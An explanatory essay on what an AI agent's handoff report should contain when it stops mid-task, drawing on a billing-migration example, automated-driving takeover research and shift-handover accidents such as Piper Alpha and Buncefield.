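# Handoff reports: what an AI agent must leave behind when it stops and a human takes over

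## What a human needs when an agent stops partway through a task

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools over many steps. It might look up a record, change it, send an email about the change, then read the result and choose the next call. The harness is the software around the model that runs these calls and records them. Agents often stop before finishing because a tool fails, a permission is missing or a person presses stop. A handoff report describes the unfinished work for whoever has to deal with it next. The recipient who continues the work, whether a person or another model, is called the successor.

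Suppose a company asks an agent to move 200 customer subscriptions from an old billing system to a new one. For each customer, the agent creates a subscription in the new system, cancels the one in the old system, and emails the customer about the change. It has also paused the nightly billing job, next due at 02:00, so that it cannot charge anyone who briefly has two subscriptions.

At 16:40 the agent stops. It has moved 120 customers but emailed only 115 of them. Customer 121 has a new subscription, but the request to cancel the old one timed out, so the cancellation may or may not have gone through. The agent has not touched the other 79 customers, 3 of whom need legal approval before anyone moves them. The billing job is still paused.

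Stopping the model does not undo any of this. The new system has 121 subscriptions that were not there this morning, 115 emails have reached customers' inboxes, and the job that brings in the company's money will not run tonight. Each of these is a side effect, a change that an agent makes outside its own memory.

Handoff is the process of passing unfinished work, and responsibility for it, to someone else. Takeover is the moment in that process when the recipient assumes control. Research on automated cars uses the same ideas. *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover* (Clark, Stanton and Revell) describes driver and automation as passing both control and responsibility between them. An agent can give up control before anyone else takes responsibility. Our agent gives up control at 16:40, but if nobody opens its report until morning, no one is responsible for the billing job at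 02:00. A driver's takeover usually takes seconds. Here the company has nine hours and twenty minutes, which is ample time, but only if somebody knows about the deadline.

### Resuming or unwinding

The person who takes over can resume the work and finish moving the customers to the new system, or unwind it and put them back where they were, perhaps because the new system calculates a tax wrongly. She starts from the same facts in both cases, but the work is quite different.

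| Part of the work | To resume | To unwind |
|---|---|---|
| 115 customers moved and emailed | Nothing more | Restore the old subscription, cancel the new one, send a correction |
| 5 customers moved but not emailed | Send the email | Restore the old subscription, cancel the new one |
| Number 121 | Check the old subscription, cancel it if it is still active, send the email | Check the old subscription, restore it if it is gone, cancel the new one |
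| 76 untouched customers, free to move | Move them and email them | Nothing |
| 3 untouched customers who need legal approval | Get the approval, then move and email them | Nothing |
| Nightly billing job | Restart it before 02:00, once number 121 is settled | Restart it before 02:00, once no customer has two active subscriptions |

Someone who resumes the task looks mostly at the bottom half of the table, and needs a list of the remaining customers and the settings the agent was using. The terms of the subscriptions the agent has already cancelled hardly matter to her. Someone who undoes the work needs those terms for each customer (the old price, any discount, and the renewal date), plus the identifier of the new subscription she has to cancel. If the agent only wrote "customer moved" 120 times, that is enough for the person resuming the task, but the person undoing it has to look up these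 details herself for every customer.

The same split applies to the emails. A human who resumes the task needs to know which 5 customers have heard nothing, while one who undoes it needs to know which 115 have already been emailed. Those emails can't be unsent, and undoing the task will make what the company told those customers untrue.

An agent generally cannot know which of the two the human will choose, so its report has to make both possible. The report also has to help the human choose, and the reason for stopping matters most here. If the agent stopped because the new system had begun to reject valid payments, carrying on with the next 76 customers would make matters worse. If it stopped because it had reached its step limit, the plan may still be sound.

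A handoff report must therefore list the completed actions, including which 120 customers the agent moved, which 115 it emailed, and that it paused the billing job. It must also list the open obligations, meaning whatever the task, or a promise made during it, still requires. If the work goes ahead, these include the remaining five emails and 79 moves. They also include any commitments the agent made in the emails it sent. If those emails promised an unchanged price, the company owes the 115 customers that price regardless of who wrote the promise. The report must also include the blockers, which are conditions that must still be met before an action is allowed, such as legal approval for three customers. Finally, it must describe the current state of every system the agent touched.

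Completed actions differ from current state because the state can change after the agent stops. If a colleague switches the billing job back on at 18:00, "The agent paused the billing job" is still true, but "The billing job is paused" is not. The cancellation for number 121 is an unknown outcome, rather than a completed or untried action, because the agent sent the request but the old system neither confirmed nor refused it.

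### Situation awareness

A list under those headings could still leave its reader lost. The usual description of what she would be missing is human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, which has three levels: perception of the relevant facts, comprehension of what they mean for the task, and projection of what is likely to happen next.

Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) apply the model to handover reports in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, using a locked door as an example. Perception is noticing that the door is locked, comprehension is understanding that it blocks the worker's current goal, and projection is anticipating that the next worker will soon need a particular key. They say a complete report should include all three.

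In the billing case, perception means knowing that the cancellation for customer 121 timed out and that the billing job is paused. Either fact alone might look like a minor technical note. Comprehension means understanding that customer 121 may now hold two active subscriptions, and that only the pause stops the company from charging for both. Projection means seeing what could happen next. If nobody acts before 02:00, the job will not run and customers whose payments are due will go unbilled. If somebody restarts it without checking customer 121 first, that customer may be charged twice. A successor who had only the two facts could work all this out, given time and some knowledge of both billing systems, but the report is meant to save her that work.

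How much of the upper two levels a report must spell out depends on who reads it. Bishop and colleagues contrast two memory aids from earlier handover research. SBAR, used in hospitals, calls for an interpreted account of how the patient is doing. PRAWNS, used in air traffic control, covers discrete facts such as the runway in use and the barometric pressure, and relies on the incoming controller's training to interpret them. Bare facts are enough between two people who do the same job in the same room every day, but the person who takes over from an agent may be whoever was on call, and may need more explanation. Bishop and colleagues also point out that a report that lists every fact without marking the ones that matter leaves the reader to interpret them. For example, listing 120 successful moves above the line about number 121 makes a report less useful, even though it is more complete.

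In research on automated driving, Clark and colleagues trace much of the danger in a handover to the driver being "out of the loop", which means the driver has stopped following what the automation is doing and so has lost situation awareness. An agent's successor can be worse placed, because she may never have followed the task at all, while the driver at least knew where the car was going. Clark and colleagues add that nuclear power plants already check that the incoming operator is ready before control changes hands, and suggest that cars may need to do the same. An agent's harness could include a similar check, for instance by having the successor confirm she has seen the 02:00 deadline before the system records her as in charge.

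### The minimal risk condition

Engineers working on automated cars have also had to define a good stop precisely. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has nearly the same definition and uses a separate term, minimal risk manoeuvre, for the driving that brings the vehicle to that condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a United Nations proposal that describes the end state in more detail. The vehicle is fully stopped with its parking brake on and possibly its hazard lights, anywhere from its current lane to the nearest parking spot.

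The level of automation determines who has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes Level 3 as automated driving in which a human must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction, and Level 4 as automated driving in which no human has to drive to mitigate risk. In the 2021 edition's Level 3 example, a feature for motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene and asks the driver to take over. She steers round it, so the car does not need to reach a minimal risk condition. In the Level 4 example, a vehicle in a city centre suffers a failure, switches on its hazard flashers, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

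An agent that stops at 16:40 and leaves a report is more like the second vehicle than the first, because nobody has to take over immediately and there is time to read. The human still needs to know whether the work can safely be left as it is.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a useful objection to SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition. SAE lets the condition vary with the type and extent of the failure, including a failure of the automated driving system itself. If the condition is whatever state the system can still reach, then a system that can only stop in its lane always succeeds, and there is no longer a distinction between Levels 3 and 4. The proposed remedy is to split the term in two. The attainable condition is the best the car can manage given all its faults, while the expected condition is what a working driving system could have managed in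 the same vehicle on the same road. The two are the same if a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, because no system could have reached the shoulder. But if a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, the car may have to stop in its lane because it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. That stop falls short of the expected condition, so it counts as a failure of the driving system even if stopping was sensible.

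Number 121 could be either kind of stop. If the old billing system had crashed, no agent could have settled the cancellation, and leaving it open was the best available end state, as with the driveshaft. But the system may have been working again within seconds, and the agent may have stopped without querying it to see whether the subscription was still active. A better agent would have checked and left the successor one problem fewer. She will want to know which happened, because in the first case she has to wait for a repair and in the second she can settle the matter herself in a few minutes.

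The word "stable" is harder to apply to agents. A car on the shoulder with its flashers on can wait a good while, but the billing migration starts to cost money at 02:00 even if nobody touches it. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) widens the condition's purpose to reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss", and the losses a stopped agent causes are mostly of the second kind. An agent's stopped state is therefore often stable only until a certain time, which the successor has to know.

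A driver who takes over a stopped car can observe most of what she needs from her seat, including her lane, the traffic and any fire. She can feel some faults before any warning reaches her, such as the burst tyre in one of SAE International's examples, but she may miss others, such as the glass that drops out of a side mirror in another. An agent's side effects are harder to see because they are spread over the old billing system, the new billing system, an email service and whatever program schedules the nightly job. Someone who opened the new billing system at 17:00 would find 121 ordinary subscriptions and no sign of trouble. The fault appears only when she compares the two billing systems, and she has no reason to compare them unless the report gives her one.

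### Transcripts, action logs and handoff reports

The harness usually keeps a transcript and an action log, but the person taking over may still need a report. The transcript is the full text that the model read and wrote, including its instructions, its tool calls and their results. The action log is a time-stamped record of what the agent tried and what happened. People often call it an audit log when it is meant for checking on the agent afterwards.

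A transcript shows how the agent came to do what it did, and it can run to hundreds of pages. An action log shows what the agent did and when. The successor needs to know what she has to do now and what she must leave alone. For number 121, the transcript might contain a passage in which the model considered retrying the cancellation and decided against it, and the action log has a timestamped request with no reply. She needs a line telling her to find out whether the old subscription is still active before anyone restarts the billing job. She could work this out from the transcript and the log, but the relevant parts are some hours of reading apart.

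Even together, the two records are incomplete. Bishop and colleagues observe that system records are precise but cover only what somebody set the system up to record, so they miss intentions and conversations. A worker's own account supplies those but suffers from omissions and faulty memory. They tested the combination on 13 unfinished tasks. People worked under time pressure and interruptions in a controlled environment, then wrote a report for whoever came next. The researchers compared each report with the true state of the task and estimated how much searching it would save a recipient. Reports that drew on both sources scored higher than reports from either alone. No recipient took up the work, so the scores measure only what the reports contained. The workers were also people rather than agents. An agent's harness captures far more of the agent's work than any workplace captures of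 an employee's, so the system records should miss less when the worker is an agent.

The log and the transcript both end when the agent stops at 16:40. If a customer replies at 17:10 to say that she never wanted to move, or a colleague restarts the billing job, neither record will show it. The person taking over can learn of these events only from the systems themselves, so a handoff report needs to give the time at which it recorded the current state.

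## What driving research shows about taking back control

Since about 2010, researchers have been timing people as they take back control from automated cars, mostly in simulators. The driver reads, plays a game or talks on the phone until the car signals that she has to drive. The researchers record how soon she responds and how well she then steers and brakes. These experiments are useful for thinking about handoffs from AI agents because a person takes over in both cases. But the driver takes over a moving car, and the only report she gets is a few beeps or a sentence or two.

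### From the request to stable control

A car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while its driver reads a newspaper. Roadworks ahead have wiped out the lane markings, and the car cannot keep its lane without them, a situation called a system limit. The car gives a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume driving, which may be a sound, a light, a vibrating seat or a combination of these. She puts the newspaper down, looks up, takes the wheel, works out where the other cars are and makes her first deliberate movement of the wheel or the brake. Her steering then takes a while to settle.

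Takeover time is how long the driver takes to resume driving after the request. The time budget is how long she has between the request and the point where the automation stops driving or reaches its limit. If the request comes 300 metres before the lane markings end, the budget at 120 km/h is nine seconds.

Researchers disagree about when takeover time ends. Some measure it to the first physical sign of readiness, such as a hand on the wheel or the press of a button. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) measure it to the first conscious input, which experimenters usually define as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10%. They argue that the time a driver needs to get physically ready hardly varies between situations, so it probably reflects little more than a reflex.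 The time to a conscious input does vary. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that the review tabulates, young drivers who faced an urgent request averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, presumably because they had more cars to take in.

Even a conscious input does not prove that the driver has understood the scene, and a quick input may be a bad one. A driver who brakes hard at once has a short takeover time but may leave the car behind her too little room to stop. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) assessed speed and quality separately. They had 57 drivers work on memory tasks of varying difficulty, then used three beeps and a line of text to give them seven seconds' warning of a crash scene ahead. They used machine-learning models to find which measurements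 best predicted how 466 takeovers went. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive movements. How well they handled the car afterwards depended more on spare capacity, the margin between what a driver can do and what the situation demands of her. Drivers rated themselves for some of the measurements after each takeover, so a driver who was pleased with how it went may have scored herself generously on everything.

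Drivers also need time to steady their control after the first input. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues put 16 drivers in a simulated traffic jam moving at 40 mph, gave them either 5 or 50 seconds' notice to take over, and tracked their first minute of manual driving. The jam cleared just before they took over, so speeding up was the sensible response. Drivers given the longer notice sped up sooner and averaged 63.9 mph over the minute, against 60.7 mph after the shorter notice, though the difference in speed had almost disappeared by the end. The researchers take the earlier acceleration as a sign that these drivers had a better grasp of the traffic, which is plausible, although there was no measurable difference in how they visually searched the road. After the short notice, drivers who had been free to watch the road needed up to 25 seconds to steady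 their position in the lane. Those who had been playing a tablet game unexpectedly showed no such instability, and the researchers suggest that the game may have kept them alert. They also cite earlier work by Merat and colleagues in which drivers took up to 40 seconds to stabilise.

Something similar happens on real roads. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises, so most drivers took over by choice rather than on request. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those, the car came nearer to a collision in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the car was closest to a collision about 1.2 seconds after the switch, on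 average. Danger can therefore keep growing after the driver is formally in charge, even when she was supposed to be watching all along. This is partly because brakes need time to act on a gap that is already shrinking, so the figures do not show that taking over made matters worse.

### Why the average is a poor target

The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues finds no single answer to how long drivers take to resume control, which matters to a designer deciding how much warning to give. It cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover cases from the literature. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 in another, and the average of these means was 2.72 seconds. Times from real cars can be shorter. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with means ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. Liang and colleagues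 calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from those data.

Much of this research studies drivers in emergencies. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examines takeovers that aren't urgent, such as when a car is about to leave the motorway at a planned exit. In a simulator at 70 mph, 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitored the system until a prompt told them to take over. They had no hazard to avoid and no deadline. Their response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been reading were slower than those who had been monitoring, and their times varied more.

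Takeover times usually have a right-skewed distribution, with most clustered at the short end and a few much longer. A driver cannot respond faster than she can hear a signal and move her hands, but she can easily spend 20 seconds finishing a paragraph, finding her glasses and checking her mirrors. The median in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment was 4.56 seconds. A car that allowed exactly that long would have given half the drivers too little time, and the slowest would have needed another 21 seconds. The mean is little better as a target, because a few slow drivers raise it but it still falls far short of the time they need. A designer has to use the slow end of the distribution instead, such as the time by which 95% or 99% of drivers have taken over.

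In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, Stanton also called on designers to accommodate the full range of response times. Eriksson added that a short warning time taken from emergency studies, such as seven seconds, could itself cause problems on a quiet road. Drivers under that pressure may swerve or brake harshly, which is acceptable to avoid a crash but otherwise endangers other road users.

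The 25.7 seconds is not a requirement either, because the driver who took that long had no reason to hurry. She might well have taken back control in five seconds if a warning had shown that the road was about to end.

### Setting the time budget

Many experimenters give distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control. Studies in the review recommend from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the researchers tested different situations and partly because some looked for a safe time and others for a comfortable one. Tanshi and Söffker found seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

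Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed figure will do, and propose that the car work out a budget for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic, sensors in the wheel and pedals, and a camera that shows where the driver is looking. The buffer is extra time added to that prediction, to cover errors in it and to give the driver time to respond to the problem once she has the wheel.

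In ten of the studies in the review, drivers needed an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budget left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds beyond that, for a total of 8.65 seconds. At 120 km/h the car covers about 288 metres in that time, so it has to detect its limit at least that far ahead. If the camera shows that the driver is absorbed in her newspaper and the car predicts a takeover time of 8 seconds, the same buffer gives a budget of 14 seconds and a distance of about 467 metres. The car can foresee a motorway exit from that far away because the exit is on the map, but it may not be able to foresee missing lane markings.

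The six-second buffer is a rough average. Wu and colleagues recommended a 15-second budget, which leaves a buffer of nearly 12 seconds. Without their study, the average drops to about 5.3 seconds. Li and colleagues directly tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that met the collision rate they had set in advance.

The formula is also circular, because the car calculates the time budget from the driver's expected takeover time, and drivers tend to take longer when they have more time. When Wu and colleagues gave drivers budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, the average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Zhang's meta-analysis found the same general pattern. A working system would have to calculate the budget and the takeover time together.

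Giving every driver a minute's warning has drawbacks. A driver who gets a request while the road ahead looks clear may take it for a false alarm and go back to her newspaper. If warnings always come far too early, she may learn that she can put off responding. Early warnings also reduce the benefit of having the car drive itself. The review therefore describes takeover quality as an inverted U. Quality rises steeply as the time budget grows past the takeover time, levels off once the driver has all the time she can use, and then falls gently.

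That curve is a hypothesis, and there is less evidence for the falling side than for the rising one. Drivers in Pampel's study did better with 50 seconds than with 5, although they could not take control before the time was up and had little opportunity to dismiss the warning. Yin and Pan found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Too short a budget can cause a crash, whereas one that is too long should lead to only a moderate decline, according to the review. If a designer has to err, the evidence favours allowing too much time.

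### What the request should say

More time helps only if the driver spends it finding out what she needs to know. Clark and colleagues looked at how people do this when the outgoing driver is a human being who can talk. They put 40 drivers, in pairs of strangers, into a simulator with two steering wheels and had each pair pass control back and forth, about once a minute, by four different methods:

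- The outgoing driver read out a checklist covering hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action, and the incoming driver repeated each item.
- The outgoing driver turned the checklist into questions, such as what was in the left-hand lane, and the incoming driver looked for the answers.
- The incoming driver asked whatever she liked.
- Nobody spoke about the road, and control changed hands after a 60-second countdown.

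Drivers rated the silent countdown and asking their own questions as less work and easier to use than either version of the checklist. Several found the read-back frustrating or pointless. But eight people thought the countdown was unsafe, and seven found it stressful. In the first five seconds after a handover, the car drifted sideways more when incoming drivers had answered checklist questions than when they had repeated the checklist or asked their own questions. The researchers suspect that searching the road for answers distracted drivers from steering.

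The pairs also did some handovers in their own way, before and after trying the four methods. The share that contained no information, only "ready", "yes" or something similar, fell from 85% before to 30% after. Without a set structure, people pass on very little information, but some practice with one changes that considerably.

Asking questions was the popular choice, but the researchers acknowledge that the incoming driver learns only what she thinks to ask about. In the billing migration, a successor who has never heard of the nightly job will not ask whether it is paused. The experiment does not show how much this matters, because the incoming driver had been driving a minute earlier and had the same road in front of her. It measured what she thought of the method and how she drove, but not what she knew when she took over.

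*Directability, Eye-gaze, and the Usage of Visual Displays*, by Clark, Stanton and Revell, describes an experiment in which a car questioned drivers before giving them control. Drivers played Tetris for one or ten minutes, then the car asked them spoken questions, five by default, about things like the colour of the vehicle in front or their current speed. Among the 30 people with usable eye-tracking data, the time spent looking at each area, such as the road or the instrument panel, matched the share of questions about it fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.71. But 60% of the questions concerned the road, where anyone about to drive would look anyway. The experiment had no handovers without questions for comparison, so it cannot show how much the questions affected where drivers looked.

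*Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles* (Clark, 2020) compares a bare alarm with fuller takeover requests. Each of 46 drivers tried three versions of a car's interface, in both routine and emergency takeovers. The first used a coloured light, beeps and clipped spoken prompts such as "supervise". The second kept the light and beeps and added icons on a display in the driver's line of sight and an assistant that spoke in whole sentences, stating the event and then the action required. The third also let the driver ask the assistant questions before a routine takeover, such as what the weather was like or how far away the exit was.

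Of the 46 drivers, 38 ranked the bare alarm last, and 29 gave first place to the assistant that answered questions. Drivers rated both assistants better than the alarm on trust, acceptance and workload. With either assistant, they also moved the wheel slightly less after taking over. Being able to ask questions improved their ratings of how well the car communicated but had no measurable effect on how they drove.

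It is hard to tell which part of the assistant helped, because the sentences, the icons and a cartoon face with changing expressions were all introduced together. The spoken messages were also less informative than their design suggests. One of them, "You are required to take control soon, please get yourself ready", tells the driver what to do but not why. Clark's experiment is decent evidence that people prefer a fuller request to a beep, but weak evidence that they drive better after hearing one. It doesn't show what a driver gains from hearing the reason for the takeover or the name of the hazard.

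### How far the comparison holds for agents

A person who takes over from an agent has to rebuild her understanding much as a driver does, and it is just as easy to mistake a sign of readiness for readiness itself. Clicking "accept" on a handoff is like putting a hand on the wheel. If the harness records her as in charge at that moment, it does so without evidence that she understands the situation. Her first conscious input would be a deliberate step in one of the billing systems, such as looking up customer 121's old subscription. Even then, she may not have understood that she must settle that account before she restarts the nightly job.

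The harness could ask her what has to happen before the job runs again, instead of only having her confirm that she has seen the 02:00 deadline. Such a check can become a formality. Clark and colleagues' car gave drivers an extra warning if they got half or more of the answers wrong, then handed over anyway. A moving car may have to do that, but a stopped agent usually doesn't, so its harness could send the successor back to the relevant line of the report.

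The times from the driving experiments don't carry over to agent handoffs, because they measure the seconds it takes to look up, find the controls and take in the scene ahead. A person taking over from an agent has to read, log in to several systems and compare what they show, which may take minutes or hours, and none of these experiments timed anything like it. The reasoning behind the time budget is still useful. Suppose that most people on call would need 40 minutes to read the report, settle number 121 and restart the billing job, but that a slow one would need two hours. With an hour's buffer before the 02:00 deadline, a company that planned for the typical person would have to reach somebody by 00:20, and one that planned for the slow person would have to do so by 23:00. As with drivers, the slow case is the one to plan for, particularly since the person on call may be asleep.

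The warning against very early requests may also apply here. A message sent at 16:40, when our agent stops, may look no more urgent than the afternoon's other messages, and everyone who saw it could be in bed by midnight. It would help to state the 02:00 deadline in the message's first line and to send a second alert closer to that time.

When nobody answers, a Level 4 car can still bring itself to a minimal risk condition, but an agent that has already stopped can do nothing more about the billing job. Whoever sets up the harness has to decide beforehand what happens in that case, whether that means calling the next person on the list or letting another program take a step that is safe in every case.

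We can also learn almost nothing from driving studies about a large part of the successor's job, which is dealing with what the agent did before it stopped. A driver who takes over hardly needs to know what the car has been doing for the past hour. All that matters is the car's present speed and position and the traffic around it, and she has no earlier commitments to keep or manoeuvres to undo. Liang and colleagues list 38 indicators that researchers have used to judge takeovers. They all concern either how the vehicle moves or how the driver behaves and feels, so a driver could do well on every one of them without knowing anything about the journey so far.

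The person taking over from the agent could see the present state of every system and still not know what to do. The new billing system doesn't show which five customers have had no email, or what the agent promised the other 115. Drivers taking back control don't have this problem, but a nurse who starts a night shift partway through another nurse's drug round has much the same one.

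## How shift workers hand over unfinished work

Staff in hospitals and on oil platforms hand over unfinished work at every change of shift, including anything that has become dangerous to touch. Investigators have traced several large accidents partly to information lost during these handovers, and researchers have observed shift changes and tested ways to improve them. In these studies, a person takes over the work, as happens when an AI agent stops. But the outgoing worker is also a person, and can usually talk to the incoming worker face to face.

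### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people, including two rescuers. The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates out of natural gas.

That day, pump A was out of service for two jobs. Each had its own permit to work, the document that authorises maintenance on a piece of equipment. One job was a general overhaul, which nobody had started. The other was to recertify the safety valve on the pump's outlet pipe. Fitters had taken the valve to the workshop and closed the pipe with a blind flange, a plate bolted over the end. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), the valve was ready to go back, but no lifting equipment was available, so the fitter suspended the permit until the next day.

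The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarizes the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry, describes how little of this reached the night shift. The supervisor returned the valve permit to the control room without telling the operators the status of the job. At the handover, people discussed the pump overhaul but not the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log had an entry about the valve. The two permits did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different places.

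About three and a half hours after the fitter suspended his permit, pump B failed and would not restart. Liquid was building up in the equipment that separates oil from gas, and would eventually have shut down the whole platform. According to a summary by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, the operators knew pump A was out for maintenance but believed the work had not begun. They reconnected its power and started it. The loose flange, which was hard to see from the pump, leaked condensate, and the vapour ignited. Most of the physical evidence was lost with the platform, so this is only the most likely sequence, based on eyewitness accounts.

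The operators' information about the overhaul was correct, and it supported their conclusion that pump A was intact. But they lacked one fact about a different job on the same pump. A successor who knew only that the nightly billing job was paused could make the same mistake by restarting it.

Piper Alpha had no written procedure for what a handover had to cover, and the lead operator decided what to include, according to an account of Cullen's findings on Human Factors 101, a website on human error at work. One member of staff told the inquiry, "It was a surprise when you found out some things which were going on." A better handover might well have prevented the first explosion, but much else had to go wrong for so many people to die. The fire pumps were on manual control and nobody could reach them, while neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas towards the fire for up to an hour.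 When the energy secretary presented Cullen's report to Parliament, he said the underlying causes were failures of communication and weak management control, according to Hansard (1990), the parliamentary record.

### Buncefield

The fuel depot at Buncefield, north of London, received petrol and other fuels through three pipelines. Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from one of its tanks and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The COMAH Competent Authority, the regulator that investigated, explains the causes in *Buncefield*. The tank's gauge stuck at 03:05, so the control room screen showed a steady level while the tank kept filling. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed, and petrol began to spill at 05:37.

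Those two faults were the immediate cause, but there is also evidence that the supervisors were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank, because two pipelines were delivering large batches of unleaded petrol at once. Their handover form had space for only one of the three pipelines, the one they controlled themselves, so the next shift learned about the other two only if somebody thought to add them. The form also covered only the position at the end of a shift, not what had happened during it. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and the operations manager did not know how often it was sticking.

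The night shift at Piper Alpha did not know about something the day shift had done, while the supervisors at Buncefield were unsure of the plant's current state. Wilkinson and Lardner (2013) add in *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* that the misunderstanding at Buncefield lasted through more than one handover. Wilkinson, who took part in the investigation, found that one supervisor had handed over to a colleague and later taken over again from that colleague's shift. Two people who pass a job back and forth are unlikely to notice an assumption they share. The same could happen if several copies of one AI model pass a task along before a human receives it.

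### What people do at shift change

In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) studied ordinary handovers rather than the failed ones described in accident reports. They checked existing notes from 422 hours of observation in NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They looked for 21 strategies drawn from earlier research at mission control and from comparisons with hospitals, and found 19 in at least one setting. The two they did not find were reading information back to the outgoing worker to confirm it and going through the topics in the same order every time.

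The observers had taken their notes for other studies, so they may have missed some strategies. Patterson and colleagues also did not measure whether any of the 19 strategies prevented errors. The strategies are worth considering because experienced people in dangerous jobs use them, but some may just be habits.

All the observed handovers were face-to-face conversations. Mission control was the only place where the outgoing worker regularly wrote a summary beforehand, a single paragraph in the log. The person taking over from an agent may have only the written report, so the report has to cover some of what these workers covered by talking.

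Mission controllers always passed on their stance, meaning what they thought of possible changes to the plan and why. In one handover, a power unit on the shuttle had a hydraulic leak, and the outgoing controller thought the crew should switch it off during re-entry. His replacement could then argue for that if somebody reopened the question. In the billing migration, somebody in finance may ring at 18:00 to demand that the nightly job go back on. To argue against this, the successor needs to know not only that the job is paused, but also that the agent paused it to avoid double charges and that customer 121 is still unsettled.

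Ambulance dispatchers left out whatever the incoming dispatcher could see for herself. A map on the screen showed where every ambulance was, so they mentioned locations only when the map was wrong. Otherwise they talked about things the map did not show, such as a broken stretcher. An agent's report could likewise leave out the list of subscriptions that the new billing system already shows.

In all four settings, the incoming worker also checked the current status independently, before or during the conversation, and looked through recent log entries. Patterson and colleagues considered using automatic logs in hospital handovers but concluded that logs could only supplement a conversation, because they did not highlight significant changes, departures from routine or urgent priorities. A language model can now pick these out of a log, which weakens the objection, but it can also pick the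 wrong ones, so the successor still needs access to the log.

Workers also avoided handing over in the middle of something critical. They finished short tasks first, and in one exceptional case a mission controller delayed the handover for several hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault. An agent that reaches its step limit could finish with the current customer before it stops, or at least check whether the last cancellation went through. The harness would have to reserve a few steps for this. But if a person has pressed stop because the agent is doing damage, the agent should take no further action.

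### SBAR, I-PASS and PRAWNS

Clark later reviewed a much larger body of research, 83 papers mostly from hospitals, aviation and the energy industry, and identified 19 handover techniques. They include talking face to face, preparing beforehand, training staff, using past information and adapting the handover to its context. The technique that came up most often was a standard protocol, usually a structured checklist. How often researchers discuss a technique is a poor guide to how well it works. Hospitals in particular have adopted many checklists, and researchers tend to write papers about each one.

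The most widely discussed technique is a fixed structure, although Patterson and colleagues never saw anyone keep to a fixed order. Differences in displays may partly explain this. Control room staff can see the state of their system at a glance, but hospital staff mostly cannot, so they have to tell each other more. A person taking over from an agent is more like the hospital staff, because no single screen shows everything the agent touched.

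The best-known structures are lists of fields whose initials form a memorable word. SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses, explains that hospitals use it partly because nurses tend to describe a patient in a broad narrative, while doctors want a few critical points. I-PASS, also from hospitals, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. PRAWNS, from air traffic control, stands for pressure, runway, area sectors, weather, non-standard priority information and strips (the slips that carry each flight's details).

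| What the successor needs to know | SBAR | I-PASS | PRAWNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening now | Situation | Illness severity | Pressure, runway, area sectors, weather, strips |
| How it came about | Background | Patient summary | No field |
| What it means | Assessment | Illness severity, patient summary | No field |
| What to do next | Recommendation | Action list | No field |
| What may go wrong, and what to do then | No field | Situation awareness and contingency planning | No field |
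| What is out of the ordinary | No field | No field | Non-standard priority information |
| Whether she has understood | No field | Synthesis by receiver | No field |

A nurse using SBAR can put a warning under "recommendation", and a controller can put one under "non-standard priority information", though neither format has a separate field for what might go wrong. I-PASS does, so a nurse using it has to write something there or leave a visible gap.

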